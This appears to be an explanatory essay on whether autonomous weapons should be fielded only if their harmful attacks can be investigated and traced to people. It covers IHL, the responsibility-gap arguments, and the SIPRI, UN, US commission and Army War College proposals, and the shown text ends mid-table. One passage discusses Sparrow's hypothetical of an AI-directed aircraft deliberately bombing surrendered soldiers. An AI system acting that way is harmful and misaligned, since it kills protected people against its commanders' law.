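# Post-incident analysis as a condition for fielding autonomous weapons

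## What are autonomous weapons, and why is it hard to say who answers for their mistakes?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, mostly to stop incoming missiles, and are now investing in kinds that can attack a wider range of targets in less controlled surroundings. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must protect, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. But when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the person who activated it did not choose the target and may not know why the weapon struck it. Some researchers and officials therefore propose that a force be allowed to field an autonomous weapon, meaning issue it for use in operations, only if investigators could later establish what it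 did in an attack, what caused it to do so, and whose decisions contributed.

### Three weapons and a definition

Many warships carry a close-in gun for missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, a radar measures the speed and direction of approaching objects, and the gun fires at whatever fits a preset pattern. A sailor watches and can stop it. People chose the pattern, but nobody aboard chooses the particular missile. Specialists call the pattern a target profile, a general description of a target by its shape, heat, radar signature or speed.

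A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. In some models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Others search for a signal, such as the emissions of an air-defence radar, and dive on the source without a person approving the strike.

A drone with onboard target recognition carries a camera and software trained on images to tell, for example, a troop carrier from a tractor. The same drone may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on how people use it. If an operator marks one vehicle on a screen and the drone only keeps itself pointed at that vehicle, the operator has chosen the target. If the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road to strike any troop carrier it finds there, the operator has chosen only a type of target and a place.

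The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, makes the same distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines, close-in guns and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already defined. The distinction does not depend on artificial intelligence (AI). Air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software, as the ICRC notes elsewhere, and many weapons use AI for navigation without being autonomous in this sense.

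Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view, since the US Defense Department and many campaigners share it, but argue that it is too broad. For some years the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had none. In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body that has drafted elements of a possible instrument on these weapons, agreed on wording close to the American definition but limited to systems capable of attacking in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this limit excludes much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill someone on the ground.

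Software that recommends targets to people falls outside the definition. Militaries call such tools decision-support systems, and *Frequently asked questions*, published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reports their use in Gaza and Ukraine. A person still approves each strike. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, described a fighter pilot who has seconds to act on a display in which a computer sorts friend from foe, and asked whether the pilot is really responsible if the display is wrong. The question of who answers for a machine's error therefore remains even when a person approves the strike, but it is harder to answer when no one does.

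### Why a civilian death does not settle the matter

Lawyers judge an attack mainly by three rules. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to move soldiers qualifies only while the army is using it for that purpose.

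Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target when the civilian harm that the attackers should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The third rule, precautions in attack, requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

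Whether someone broke these rules depends on what they expected when they made the decision, what they could have found out and what else they could have done, so the number of dead does not by itself prove a violation.

Suppose a drone hunting for troop carriers destroys a lorry full of fleeing families. If the commander had recent surveillance showing an empty road, the drone had reliably rejected lorries in realistic tests, and the families came out of a side track that nobody knew about, then quite possibly no one violated IHL. Now suppose the commander knew that refugees used the road. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, to activate an autonomous weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. If the commander had no idea what besides a troop carrier might trigger the drone, the ICRC regards that as indiscriminate too. The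 wreck would look the same in all three cases, so an inquiry can tell them apart only by finding out what people knew, expected and decided.

An investigation into a strike by an autonomous weapon also has to look further back. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or where, or when, so they have to make the legal judgement before activating it. The ICRC says this judgement must cover all possible strikes over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for changes the user can reasonably foresee. It treats the attack as beginning at activation, although it concedes that views differ on this. If the drone flies for two hours before it finds the lorry, the most important decisions may have been made at least two hours before the strike, some of them years earlier.

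### The people behind one attack

Engineers at the imaginary drone's manufacturer collect and label the images used to train its recognition software. They decide which vehicles count as troop carriers, how many pictures of ordinary lorries to include, and whether those pictures show lorries in snow, at dusk or half hidden by trees. They also set how close a match must be before the drone treats an object as a target. With a looser setting, the drone misses fewer troop carriers but hits more lorries.

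Test teams, first from the company and then usually from the armed forces, choose the trial conditions and decide what error rate to tolerate. They have to examine more than the software, because the sensor may fail to pick up the features the software needs, or the warhead may miss a vehicle that the software has identified correctly. An enemy may also try to deceive the drone, which is hard to reproduce on a test range.

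The legal review comes next. In it, a state checks whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires this review of the states that have joined, even for weapons they buy ready-made. Government lawyers, ideally working with engineers, decide whether the drone could lawfully do its job in the conditions the state intends it for, and they may attach limits. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that relatively few states were known to carry out such reviews regularly. A software update that changes how the drone picks targets calls for a new review, so someone has to decide whether an update makes such a change.

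Procurement officials at the defence ministry then decide whether to buy the drone despite the faults found in testing, and what training and instructions to pay for. By the time a brigade receives the drone, a known weakness with lorries at dusk may be mentioned only in one line of a manual.

The commander who plans the mission, with intelligence staff and a legal adviser, decides where the drone may search, for how long, against which targets and based on what information about civilians. Finally, an operator activates the drone and, if the design and radio link allow, watches the flight and can abort it. The operator is the person closest to the deaths and very likely knows the least about the training images.

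None of the decisions in this sequence has to look reckless. The engineers may have relied on the testers to catch errors, and the testers on commanders to keep the drone away from civilian traffic. Boulanin and colleagues point out that governments had not settled whether one person or several are responsible for using an autonomous weapon, or how their separate contributions combine.

### The accountability gap

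Two philosophical papers describe an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can properly be held responsible. They argue that this problem is more fundamental than the number of people involved.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility requires control, so we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual divides the responsibility. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then uses the machine takes over control from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The same division applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. The owner is to blame if it burns the house down in the usual way, and the maker is to blame if it explodes.

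Machines that learn upset this division. Engineers train a neural network by showing it examples and adjusting the numerical strengths of its internal connections until it produces the right outputs. They don't write a rule for telling one object from another and can't find one by inspecting the finished network, although they can test it. Some systems also keep learning in use, by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't tell it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Neither had enough control over that movement to deserve the blame.

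Matthias mostly discussed civilian machines, such as lifts and cancer-screening software, and thought that society could not do without them. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the problem to war and concluded that autonomous weapons should be prohibited. He argued that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because killing people without such responsibility treats them like vermin. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

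Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. A system that really makes its own choices will also sometimes make choices that its designers neither intended nor predicted. The commanding officer sent the aircraft, but the officer's orders did not determine what it did, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and Sparrow did not believe that machines would be able to. He compared the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear the blame themselves. He concluded that fielding such weapons is unfair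 either to the people they kill or to the officer who is held responsible.

Sparrow's argument applies less to the three weapons described earlier than his paper's reputation suggests. He granted that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, where a commander who opens fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray and answers for it. His argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own, which a close-in gun does not do. Matthias's argument requires a weaker premise, only that nobody could have predicted or controlled the particular act, and the drone with trained recognition software comes much closer to meeting it.

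Even there, responsibility depends largely on whether knowing the odds of an error is enough to be held responsible for it. Nobody could have predicted that the drone would strike this lorry on this afternoon, but its testers might well have known that it mistakes one lorry in fifty for a troop carrier. Matthias dismissed such figures because they cannot rule out an individual error. The artillery comparison suggests that knowing the odds is enough, and it seems the better guide for weapons, because their users accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The ICRC's reading of IHL broadly supports this view, since it holds that a commander who cannot sufficiently understand and predict a weapon's effects should not use it. Fault may then lie in the decision to activate or issue the drone, even if there was none in the strike.

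### Missing facts and missing fault

Discussions of the responsibility gap often treat two different problems as one. Investigators may not know what happened, for example because the drone blew up with its target, nobody kept the mission settings, and the manufacturer will not say how it trained the software. Or they may know everything and still find nobody at fault. Sparrow distinguished the two problems when he wrote that it is sometimes very hard to determine who is responsible for a death in war, and that sometimes no one could justly be held responsible. But a sentence or two later he combined them, condemning any weapon that makes it typically impossible "to identify or hold individuals responsible".

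His own example belongs entirely to the second problem. He stipulated that the machine acted with full knowledge of the situation, without any targeting error or confusion in the orders, so a perfect recording of the flight would not change his argument. In the case of the destroyed lorry, by contrast, nobody can tell the lawful version from the unlawful one until they have the test results, the intelligence about the road and the commander's instructions. Without these records, an ordinary failure by an identifiable person can pass for an accident that was nobody's fault.

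The condition directly addresses the problem of missing facts. It requires traceability, the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people who developed and used it. Boulanin and colleagues list traceability as one of three things that respect for IHL presupposes when an autonomous weapon is used. The condition's effect on the problem of missing fault is indirect. The recovered facts may show that officials issued the drone after testers had warned them about lorries, or that everyone took reasonable care and the families still died. A finding of fault does not by itself make a person criminally liable, or the state liable for a breach of international law, because each kind of liability has its own legal requirements.

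## What does the proposal say, and who has made it?

The proposal is that autonomous weapons should be fielded only if investigators can reconstruct a harmful attack, identify its cause and connect that cause to people's decisions. It has no single author and no agreed text. Since 2013, a UN human rights expert, several groups of researchers, a US government commission and an analyst at the US Army War College have proposed rules of this kind, some as law and others as advice to armed forces.

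The fullest version of the proposal comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how a state could trace a breach of international humanitarian law (IHL) to the people responsible. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) turns the answer into a proposal for regulation.

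### What investigators would have to establish

To reconstruct how the drone destroyed a lorry full of fleeing families, investigators would need to know when the operator activated the drone, where it flew, what its camera picked up on the way, how the software classified the lorry, and whether anyone had a chance to abort. Survivors and satellite images can supply some of this, but the classification exists only as data, on the drone or wherever the drone sent it.

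Even a complete sequence of events may not reveal the cause. The software may have mistaken the lorry for a troop carrier, or it may have correctly identified a troop carrier but missed it because of a steering fault. Someone may have deliberately set the drone to attack lorries. Boulanin and Bo want investigators to be able to tell a technical failure from unlawful conduct by users or developers. This is already hard with conventional weapons. Bo and colleagues report that critics accuse some past inquiries of too readily concluding that an incident was a regrettable accident when the real cause was misconduct or a systemic problem.

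An ordinary accident inquiry could stop at the cause, but the condition also requires investigators to connect the harm to people. If the software did mistake the lorry, they would ask who accepted its error rate, who knew about it, and who sent the drone to a road that refugees were using. Experts disagree about whether autonomy makes such links harder to find. Bo and colleagues describe one view that harm originating in complex code is difficult to trace to anyone's intention. At a workshop in February 2022, some government representatives told them the opposite, arguing that users have to program the conditions for an attack in advance, so the weapon carries out an intention they have already spelled out. That argument is convincing for a close-in gun, whose target profile people wrote down. For the drone, it applies to the search area and the type of target, which the commander chose,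 but not to what the network learned to treat as a troop carrier.

Under the condition, an inquiry must be possible, but nobody has to hold one. A state has to apply the condition before the weapon has harmed anybody, so someone must predict whether an investigation could succeed. Bo and colleagues suggest that states use the legal review to assess how opaque a weapon's software is. That procedure already exists, but it would leave the judgement to the state that wants the weapon.

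### SIPRI's proposal

Governments at the UN had spent years discussing what people must do before an attack to keep it lawful. Bo and colleagues, funded by the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries, asked how a state would find out afterwards who had broken the law, and used the answer to look for limits on the weapons themselves. They argue that states have a duty to repress war crimes and suppress other breaches of IHL, and cannot do so without establishing whether someone acted unlawfully and who it was. They conclude that a weapon with features that prevent an effective investigation would probably be incompatible with that duty, so states should neither develop nor use it.

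The step from a duty to investigate to a rule about weapons is open to challenge, because an ordinary artillery shell records nothing and is destroyed when it explodes, yet nobody calls it unlawful for that reason. The best answer is that investigators can ask the gunners why they fired at a particular building. When an autonomous weapon selects a lorry as its target, no person can explain that choice, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

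Boulanin and Bo argue that if states ban some autonomous weapons, the ban should expressly cover technical features and forms of human-machine interaction that make it impossible to trace the cause of a harmful incident. For example, a control system might let several operators redraw a drone's search area in flight without recording which of them did it. For all other autonomous weapons, states could require traceability in design and use.

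Their most far-reaching suggestion is that the ban could include "unexplainable machine learning algorithms". They also write that the machine learning used in target recognition is not currently explainable. Together, these statements would rule out the imaginary drone and probably any other weapon that picks its targets with a trained network.

But they wrote "could", and the standard they set for permitted weapons is looser. The targeting algorithms must be transparent, explainable and open to questioning to the degree investigators need to identify unlawful conduct and the people to blame for it. A weapon might meet this standard even if its network is not fully understood. Suppose testers had warned that the drone mistakes one lorry in fifty for a troop carrier, and a commander sent it down a refugee route anyway. Investigators could trace the deaths to the commander's decision without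 knowing which features of the image caused the error. If the drone had never failed in tests and everyone had good reason to think the road was empty, investigators would have much less evidence, and it would matter more how the network had identified the target.

The rest of the requirement concerns organisations. States would draw up a scheme of responsibility that sets out who must do what, when and where, and at what point one person's job ends and the next person's begins. Bo and colleagues add decision logs, which record who took each decision. For the drone, the scheme might make a named test officer responsible for reporting errors with lorries, and a named commander responsible for reading that report before choosing a search area. The log would show whether they did so. The scheme would also let people rely in good faith on the work of those before them, which Bo and colleagues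 call "responsible reliance".

They expect that breaches involving autonomous weapons will often result from several people failing to do their part, and less often from one person's deliberate crime. They therefore emphasise two kinds of inquiry that the debate had largely ignored. Administrative investigations can examine misconduct short of a war crime and faults in the wider system, while safety investigations look for technical failures. A criminal inquiry into the drone's operator might find nothing to prosecute, but an administrative one could still examine why the warning about lorries never reached the brigade.

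### Earlier versions

The idea is about as old as the UN debate on these weapons. In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, worried that none of the candidates for responsibility, from programmers and manufacturers to commanders and political leaders, would be suitable. Heyns listed several possible remedies. States could assign responsibility in advance, which Heyns credited to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. They could also allow such weapons only if they carried recording devices and someone reviewed all the footage whenever one killed, "regardless of the status of the individual killed".

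This last condition is broader than the later versions because the death of an enemy soldier in battle would trigger a review, just as the death of a child would. But it is much narrower in what the review would examine, because footage does not show how the software classified what the camera recorded, or who had approved the mission and on what information.

Heyns also wrote that using a weapon should count as unlawful if its nature makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, and cited Sparrow's paper in support. This resembles SIPRI's ban on untraceable weapons, but Heyns was concerned mainly that no one would be at fault, while Bo and colleagues were concerned mainly that the facts would be missing. Heyns also did not think that recordings could settle whether the weapons were acceptable. In his report, he treated whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person as the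 overriding question, and held that if the answer is no, nothing else can justify using one.

In the same year, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote a working paper on how to check compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bo and colleagues cite it for the idea of a "glass box", the reverse of a black box, which would give investigators access to key information about what a weapon did and on what basis. Some governments like the idea that such records could make autonomous weapons easier to investigate than older ones. Britain, one of these governments, called in 2018 for an auditable trail of the people who decide to field any weapon.

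Another line of work began from the demand that people be able to understand military AI. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) examined the widely held view that such systems must do what people expect and for intelligible reasons. An understandable weapon should be easier to investigate, but meeting one demand does not guarantee meeting the other. A commander may fully understand a simple weapon that keeps no record of what it did, and a drone may record every frame of its flight without anyone being able to tell why it chose its target.

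The work on understanding also exposed a difficulty in turning the condition into a rule. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, an article introducing the study, noted that it was not clear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold of understandability. SIPRI's standard of "enough" explanation to identify the people to blame has the same difficulty. The vocabulary adds to the problem because, according to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, people in international debates use "transparency" to cover explainability, predictability and reliability, among other things. But a weapon could be highly reliable and still leave investigators with no evidence when it does fail.

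Article 36, a British campaigning group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, proposes making explanation itself the legal requirement. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* borrows from civilian law, where some rules oblige organisations to make automated systems intelligible and to explain decisions to the people they harm. The group argues that a similar duty for autonomous weapons would prohibit some designs. For the designs still allowed, it would give reviewers something to check before fielding and help lawyers judge an attack afterwards. SIPRI similarly combines a ban with a requirement, but it asks for explanation only as a means of tracing responsibility.

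The most explicit American statement came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) wrote *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance that the commission appended to its final report. They imagined a case in which a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the laws of war. They wrote that an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from documents including audit trails, which are chronological records of what a system did and what people did with it. They thought accountability would be "elusive if not impossible" without policies that require the technology for this and enforcement of those policies.

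Besides asking for a recording, Horvitz and colleagues said that the people overseeing an AI system must have the technical capacity to understand what in it caused the disputed outcome, and that agencies should document who is accountable for each stage, including the system's purchase, authorisation and operation. How much explanation a person needs would depend on who they are and how much time they have, so a tribunal could expect more than an operator during a mission. The guidance acknowledges that this would make AI systems more expensive, and that engineers would have to weigh the value of the data against the bandwidth, computing power and storage it uses.

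Horvitz and colleagues wanted Congress to be able to use the documentation, because an agency might not always assess itself adequately. But they noted that no external oversight body dedicated to AI in national security existed at the time. Their guidance was a set of recommended practices for US agencies using many kinds of AI, which is weaker than a legal bar on fielding a particular weapon.

### A military version from 2026

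In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph the US Army War College published in January 2026, Deveraux (2026) writes as a planner who expects to use autonomous weapons. Deveraux assumes that these weapons will spread within a few years and that some will inevitably attack something their users did not intend. Deveraux argues that American policy explains how to develop the weapons but gives commanders too little guidance on using them. The monograph proposes rules on training, who may authorise an attack, restrictions and accountability.

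The proposal would require a unit to investigate whenever an autonomous weapon did not perform as expected. The team would need the expertise to find technical faults, and it would examine the entire mission, including how people identified targets, chose the weapon and made the final decision. Units might also report every use of such a weapon. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps, modelled on the one for military aviation, so that developers, trainers and users could learn from a failure. The purpose is at least as much to prevent the next error as to find someone to punish, and Deveraux stresses that a commander need not lose their job over an unintended attack.

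Machine learning is opaque, so people may be unable to explain an autonomous weapon's choices. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states may need to prohibit a weapon that nobody can explain, while Deveraux suggests that it may remain usable as long as the armed forces audit it more closely. A US Defense Department directive already requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain autonomous weapons. Deveraux calls the demand for explanation ambitious, given how such systems work, and expects that it may at least need exceptions, in which case policy might have to move towards auditing and reporting after the event.

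### Where the versions differ

The table compares the four versions that say most about investigations.

| Version | Ban, requirement or good practice | Who investigates | Who sees the results | Explain the machine's reasons or record its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2013 | A possible condition for use | Left open | Left open | Record: review of all footage after every killing |
| Horvitz and colleagues, 2021 | Recommended practice for US agencies | An investigating body or military tribunal | Overseers within government, and Congress | Both, with the depth of explanation depending on the audience |
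| Bo and colleagues, 2022, and Boulanin and Bo, 2023 | Ban on untraceable systems, requirement for the rest | The state itself, other states, and bodies such as the International Criminal Court | Unsettled: outside investigators may not get the same access to logs | Both, with enough explanation to identify the people to blame |
| Deveraux, 2026 | Good practice, to be written into military policy | The armed forces, with technical experts | Those who develop, train with and use the weapons | Mainly record, because explanation may not be achievable |

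The SIPRI version mainly regulates the weapon, while Deveraux's regulates what the armed forces do after something goes wrong. A state that followed only the SIPRI version could field a fully traceable drone and never open its logs. If it followed only Deveraux's, it might investigate every mishap and find that the drone had left nothing to examine. Heyns's suggestion requires both a recording device and a review, but too little information to establish who was at fault.

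The versions also differ in what triggers an inquiry. Deveraux would require one when a weapon did not perform as expected, while SIPRI would require one after any harmful incident. If the drone attacked the lorry because its settings allowed it to, and the commander should never have sent it to that road, the drone performed as its designers expected. An inquiry limited to malfunctions would miss the commander's mistake. Deveraux would keep the existing procedures for reviewing conventional strikes, which might catch that mistake, but SIPRI's broader trigger is safer for civilians.

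Access to the evidence is the least developed part of all four. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators generally depend on a state's willingness to share information, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. They call it a "sensitive question" whether internal and external investigators should have equal access to digital logs. A force has a plausible military reason to refuse, because an enemy might learn from the logs how to fool its drones. But if only the force that launched the drone can read them, the weapon could fully meet the condition while the families' own government and any international court learn nothing about why the lorry was hit.

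## Does the law already require that attacks can be investigated?

Existing law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes, but no treaty expressly forbids a weapon for making its attacks hard to investigate. Bo and colleagues argue that such a ban follows from the duty to investigate. Their argument works for a weapon that would make almost any investigation fail, but it is weaker for one that leaves some questions unanswered, because many ordinary weapons do that too.

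### The duties to repress and suppress

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 distinguish grave breaches, which are serious violations that the treaties list, such as wilfully killing a prisoner of war, from all other violations. Under Article 49 of the First Convention and its counterparts in the other three, states must pass laws to punish grave breaches, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Lawyers call this the duty to repress. For other violations, the duty is only to suppress them, which leaves states a wide choice of measures. Bo and colleagues mention criminal trials, disciplinary hearings and new regulations.

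The lists from 1949 mostly protect people in enemy hands, so they would not normally cover families travelling in a lorry that a drone hits. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I covers them if the attacker wilfully targeted civilians, or launched an indiscriminate attack knowing that it would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 86 extends the duties to failures to act. Article 87 requires commanders to report breaches by their subordinates and, where appropriate, to begin disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The protocol binds only states that have joined it, and the United States has not.

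These articles imply a duty to investigate, because a state cannot search for a suspect without first finding out what happened. The duty is explicit in Rule 158 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Rule 158 requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces, or on their territory, and to prosecute the suspects where appropriate. It also covers civil wars, to which the provisions on grave breaches do not apply.

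An allegation or suspicion of a crime triggers the duty to investigate, but a civilian death alone does not. If survivors report that soldiers had been waving refugees down the road all morning, the state has reason to suspect that the commander knew about the refugees. If the strike looks like a malfunction, officials may decide there is no crime to investigate, although they can hardly be sure without investigating.

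### What makes an investigation effective

The treaties do not specify how to investigate. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points out that each state decides for itself what counts as "sufficient evidence" for a war crimes charge. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of war and human rights, published *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* in response to a lack of legal detail and wide differences in what states do. The Geneva Academy's presentation of the project, *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), lists some of the reasons, including obligations that IHL leaves implicit and an unsettled relationship with human rights law. Human rights courts have developed stricter standards for investigating killings by state agents, but governments disagree about how far those standards apply in combat.

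In an effective investigation, as Bo and colleagues summarise the guidelines, investigators act in good faith and use all feasible means to establish the facts and causes of an incident. They should also be independent and impartial, and start promptly. A commander who ordered a strike should therefore not investigate it.

The guidelines combine binding law with policy and good practice. The law requires a state to investigate suspected war crimes. Bo and colleagues class it only as good practice to set up recording and reporting in advance, for example through digital logs, soldiers' body cameras or a report after each use of force. A government legal adviser told them that such measures ensure that "nothing disappears along the way". But a force that fights without them breaks no general rule of IHL.

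The requirement to use all feasible means does not fill this gap either. The guidelines do not expect investigators to visit the site of a strike when continued fighting makes that impossible. By the same reasoning, a state whose drone recorded nothing could claim that it had done everything feasible by interviewing the operator and photographing the wreck. The standard therefore requires less of a state whose weapon leaves less evidence. It would cover the weapon's design only if it were applied earlier, when the state could still have bought a drone that kept records.

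### From the duty to the condition

Laid out in steps, the argument for the condition runs as follows:

1. A state must investigate suspected war crimes and suppress other violations of IHL.
2. It cannot do this if a weapon hides the cause of the harm.
3. A state may not field a weapon that would prevent it from carrying out its legal duties.
4. It may therefore not field a weapon that hides the cause of the harm.

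States have a well-established duty to investigate war crimes. The law's requirements for lesser violations are less clear, because a state may be able to suppress them by retraining its soldiers without reconstructing any particular attack. The Just Security article warns against focusing only on war crimes, since states must also suppress violations that result from poor training or insufficient testing. If that is right, the condition has to cover more than the evidence a prosecutor would want.

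An inquiry that never finds the cause of an attack can still succeed, depending on its purpose. On 5 June 1998, during a war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft twice dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, about an hour apart. Ethiopia said 53 people died, including twelve schoolchildren. Eritrea admitted one strike, called it an accident, and said it had programmed the aircraft's aiming computers for military targets several kilometres away. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two governments had set up to settle claims from the war, examined the bombing in its *Partial Award* (2004).

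The arbitrators did not believe that Eritrea had meant to bomb civilians, but they never established why the bombs fell where they did. The ground crew may have loaded the same wrong data into both computers, or the first pilot may have released the bombs too early and the second aimed at the smoke. The arbitrators still found "a lack of essential care", because two of three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets and Eritrea had not taken appropriate steps afterwards to prevent a recurrence.

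So a tribunal can find fault without knowing the cause. But these arbitrators were judging a state, which is responsible for its pilots, programmers and commanders alike. A prosecutor could not have learned from their findings whom to charge, so a hidden cause makes it harder to identify a guilty person than to bring a claim against a state. The arbitrators also had more than one failure to reason from. If several drones hit lorries in the same week, investigators could draw a similar conclusion about the force that sent them, but after a single strike they would need to know much more about the drone.

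### Shells and mines

Artillery shells are lawful even though they leave no record, so a weapon is not necessarily unlawful because it gets in the way of a state's duties. But states must carry out their treaties in good faith, and a government that deliberately bought a weapon because nobody could investigate its attacks would be evading the law.

The reply that investigators can question the gunners is harder to apply to a landmine, because nobody chooses who steps on one. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a March 2026 article in the Oxford Political Review, uses the Eritrea–Ethiopia tribunal to compare mines with newer autonomous weapons. According to the article, the tribunal's final decision awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines, and did not treat the mines' lack of human oversight as breaking the chain of responsibility.

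The tribunal's 2004 award, which concerns only the central part of the front, supports the comparison in one respect. Eritrean troops had laid mines in front of their trenches. When an Ethiopian offensive drove them out in May 2000, they left the mines behind, and the mines killed returning villagers. To decide whether laying the mines was unlawful, the arbitrators asked where the troops had put them and for what purpose. Because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, the arbitrators did not need to know why one had exploded under a particular villager.

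For the imaginary drone, the corresponding decision is to activate it over a certain road. If the commander knew that refugees were using that road, investigators could treat the drone much like a mine and would need few details of its flight. The comparison fails when the case depends on what the drone's software classifies as a troop carrier. Unlike people who lay mines, the people who use a trained network may not know what sets it off, in which case questioning them will not help. On the ICRC's reading, activating such a weapon without knowing what might trigger it is already unlawful. The clearest legal objection to an opaque weapon may therefore concern its use and not depend on the duty to investigate.

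In another respect, the award counts against the idea that existing law contains the condition. While Eritrean troops held their trenches, they should have taken reasonable precautions, such as fences or warning signs, wherever civilians might walk into the mines. The arbitrators had no evidence about whether the troops had done so. Because they required clear and convincing proof, they found no unlawful use of mines on this part of the front. They rejected the claims about shelling for a similar reason, since nobody could show what the gunners had been aiming at. They never suggested that Eritrea should have fought with weapons that left better evidence. The lack of evidence worked against the victims, which is a good reason to want the condition but also a sign that states do not yet have to meet it.

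The award also includes a precedent for adding such a duty. The arbitrators held that a rule on recording the location of minefields, from a 1980 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had become customary law. The rule mainly helps people find and clear mines, and a map of a minefield does not explain why anyone died in it. Still, states have made record-keeping a legal duty for one weapon that acts without a person present, and they did so by negotiating a specific rule rather than relying on a general duty to investigate.

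Bo and colleagues have a strong case if they mean a weapon that would routinely prevent a state from telling a war crime from an accident. The comparison with shells and mines suggests that a weapon that sometimes loses evidence, or leaves part of its behaviour unexplained, would not be unlawful for that reason unless states agreed on a new rule.

### Whether a legal review can apply the condition

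The legal review under Article 36 covers Additional Protocol I and any other international law that binds the state. On a narrow reading, reviewers ask only whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully. A close-in gun that reliably fires only at missiles would then pass even if it kept no log. On a broader reading, the "other" law includes the duty to repress grave breaches, so reviewers could reject a weapon whose attacks nobody could investigate. But that reading assumes that the duty restricts which weapons a state may field, which is the point in dispute.

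In practice the two questions overlap. To judge whether the drone can be used lawfully, reviewers have to learn what triggers it and how often it mistakes a lorry for a troop carrier, and they may have to reject software whose behaviour they cannot predict. Bo and colleagues propose that reviewers also assess how opaque the software is. Even that assessment would not tell them whether the drone stores its mission settings, or whether anyone outside the manufacturer can read the files. A defence ministry could add these questions to its review procedure without first settling what Article 36 requires.

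The review also produces evidence. If reviewers approve the drone only for roads without civilian traffic, that limit should appear in the weapon's manual, and an investigator can later compare it with what the commander did. Test results from the same period can help show whether people should have foreseen a fault.

### Who investigates, and what can follow

An inquiry usually begins with a report, which may come from a soldier, a commander's damage assessment, another government, local residents or a civil society group. Officials then decide whether there are reasonable grounds to go further. Bo and colleagues write that the US armed forces investigate reports they classify as credible. Investigators often start without knowing whether they are looking for a criminal, a breach by the state or a broken part. The table lists the main types of inquiry that Bo and colleagues describe.

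| Investigation | What starts it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Post-strike assessment | In some forces, every use of force | Lessons for later attacks, compensation or voluntary payments, sometimes prosecution |
| Safety investigation | Usually a technical mishap | Technical improvements, or a further accident investigation |
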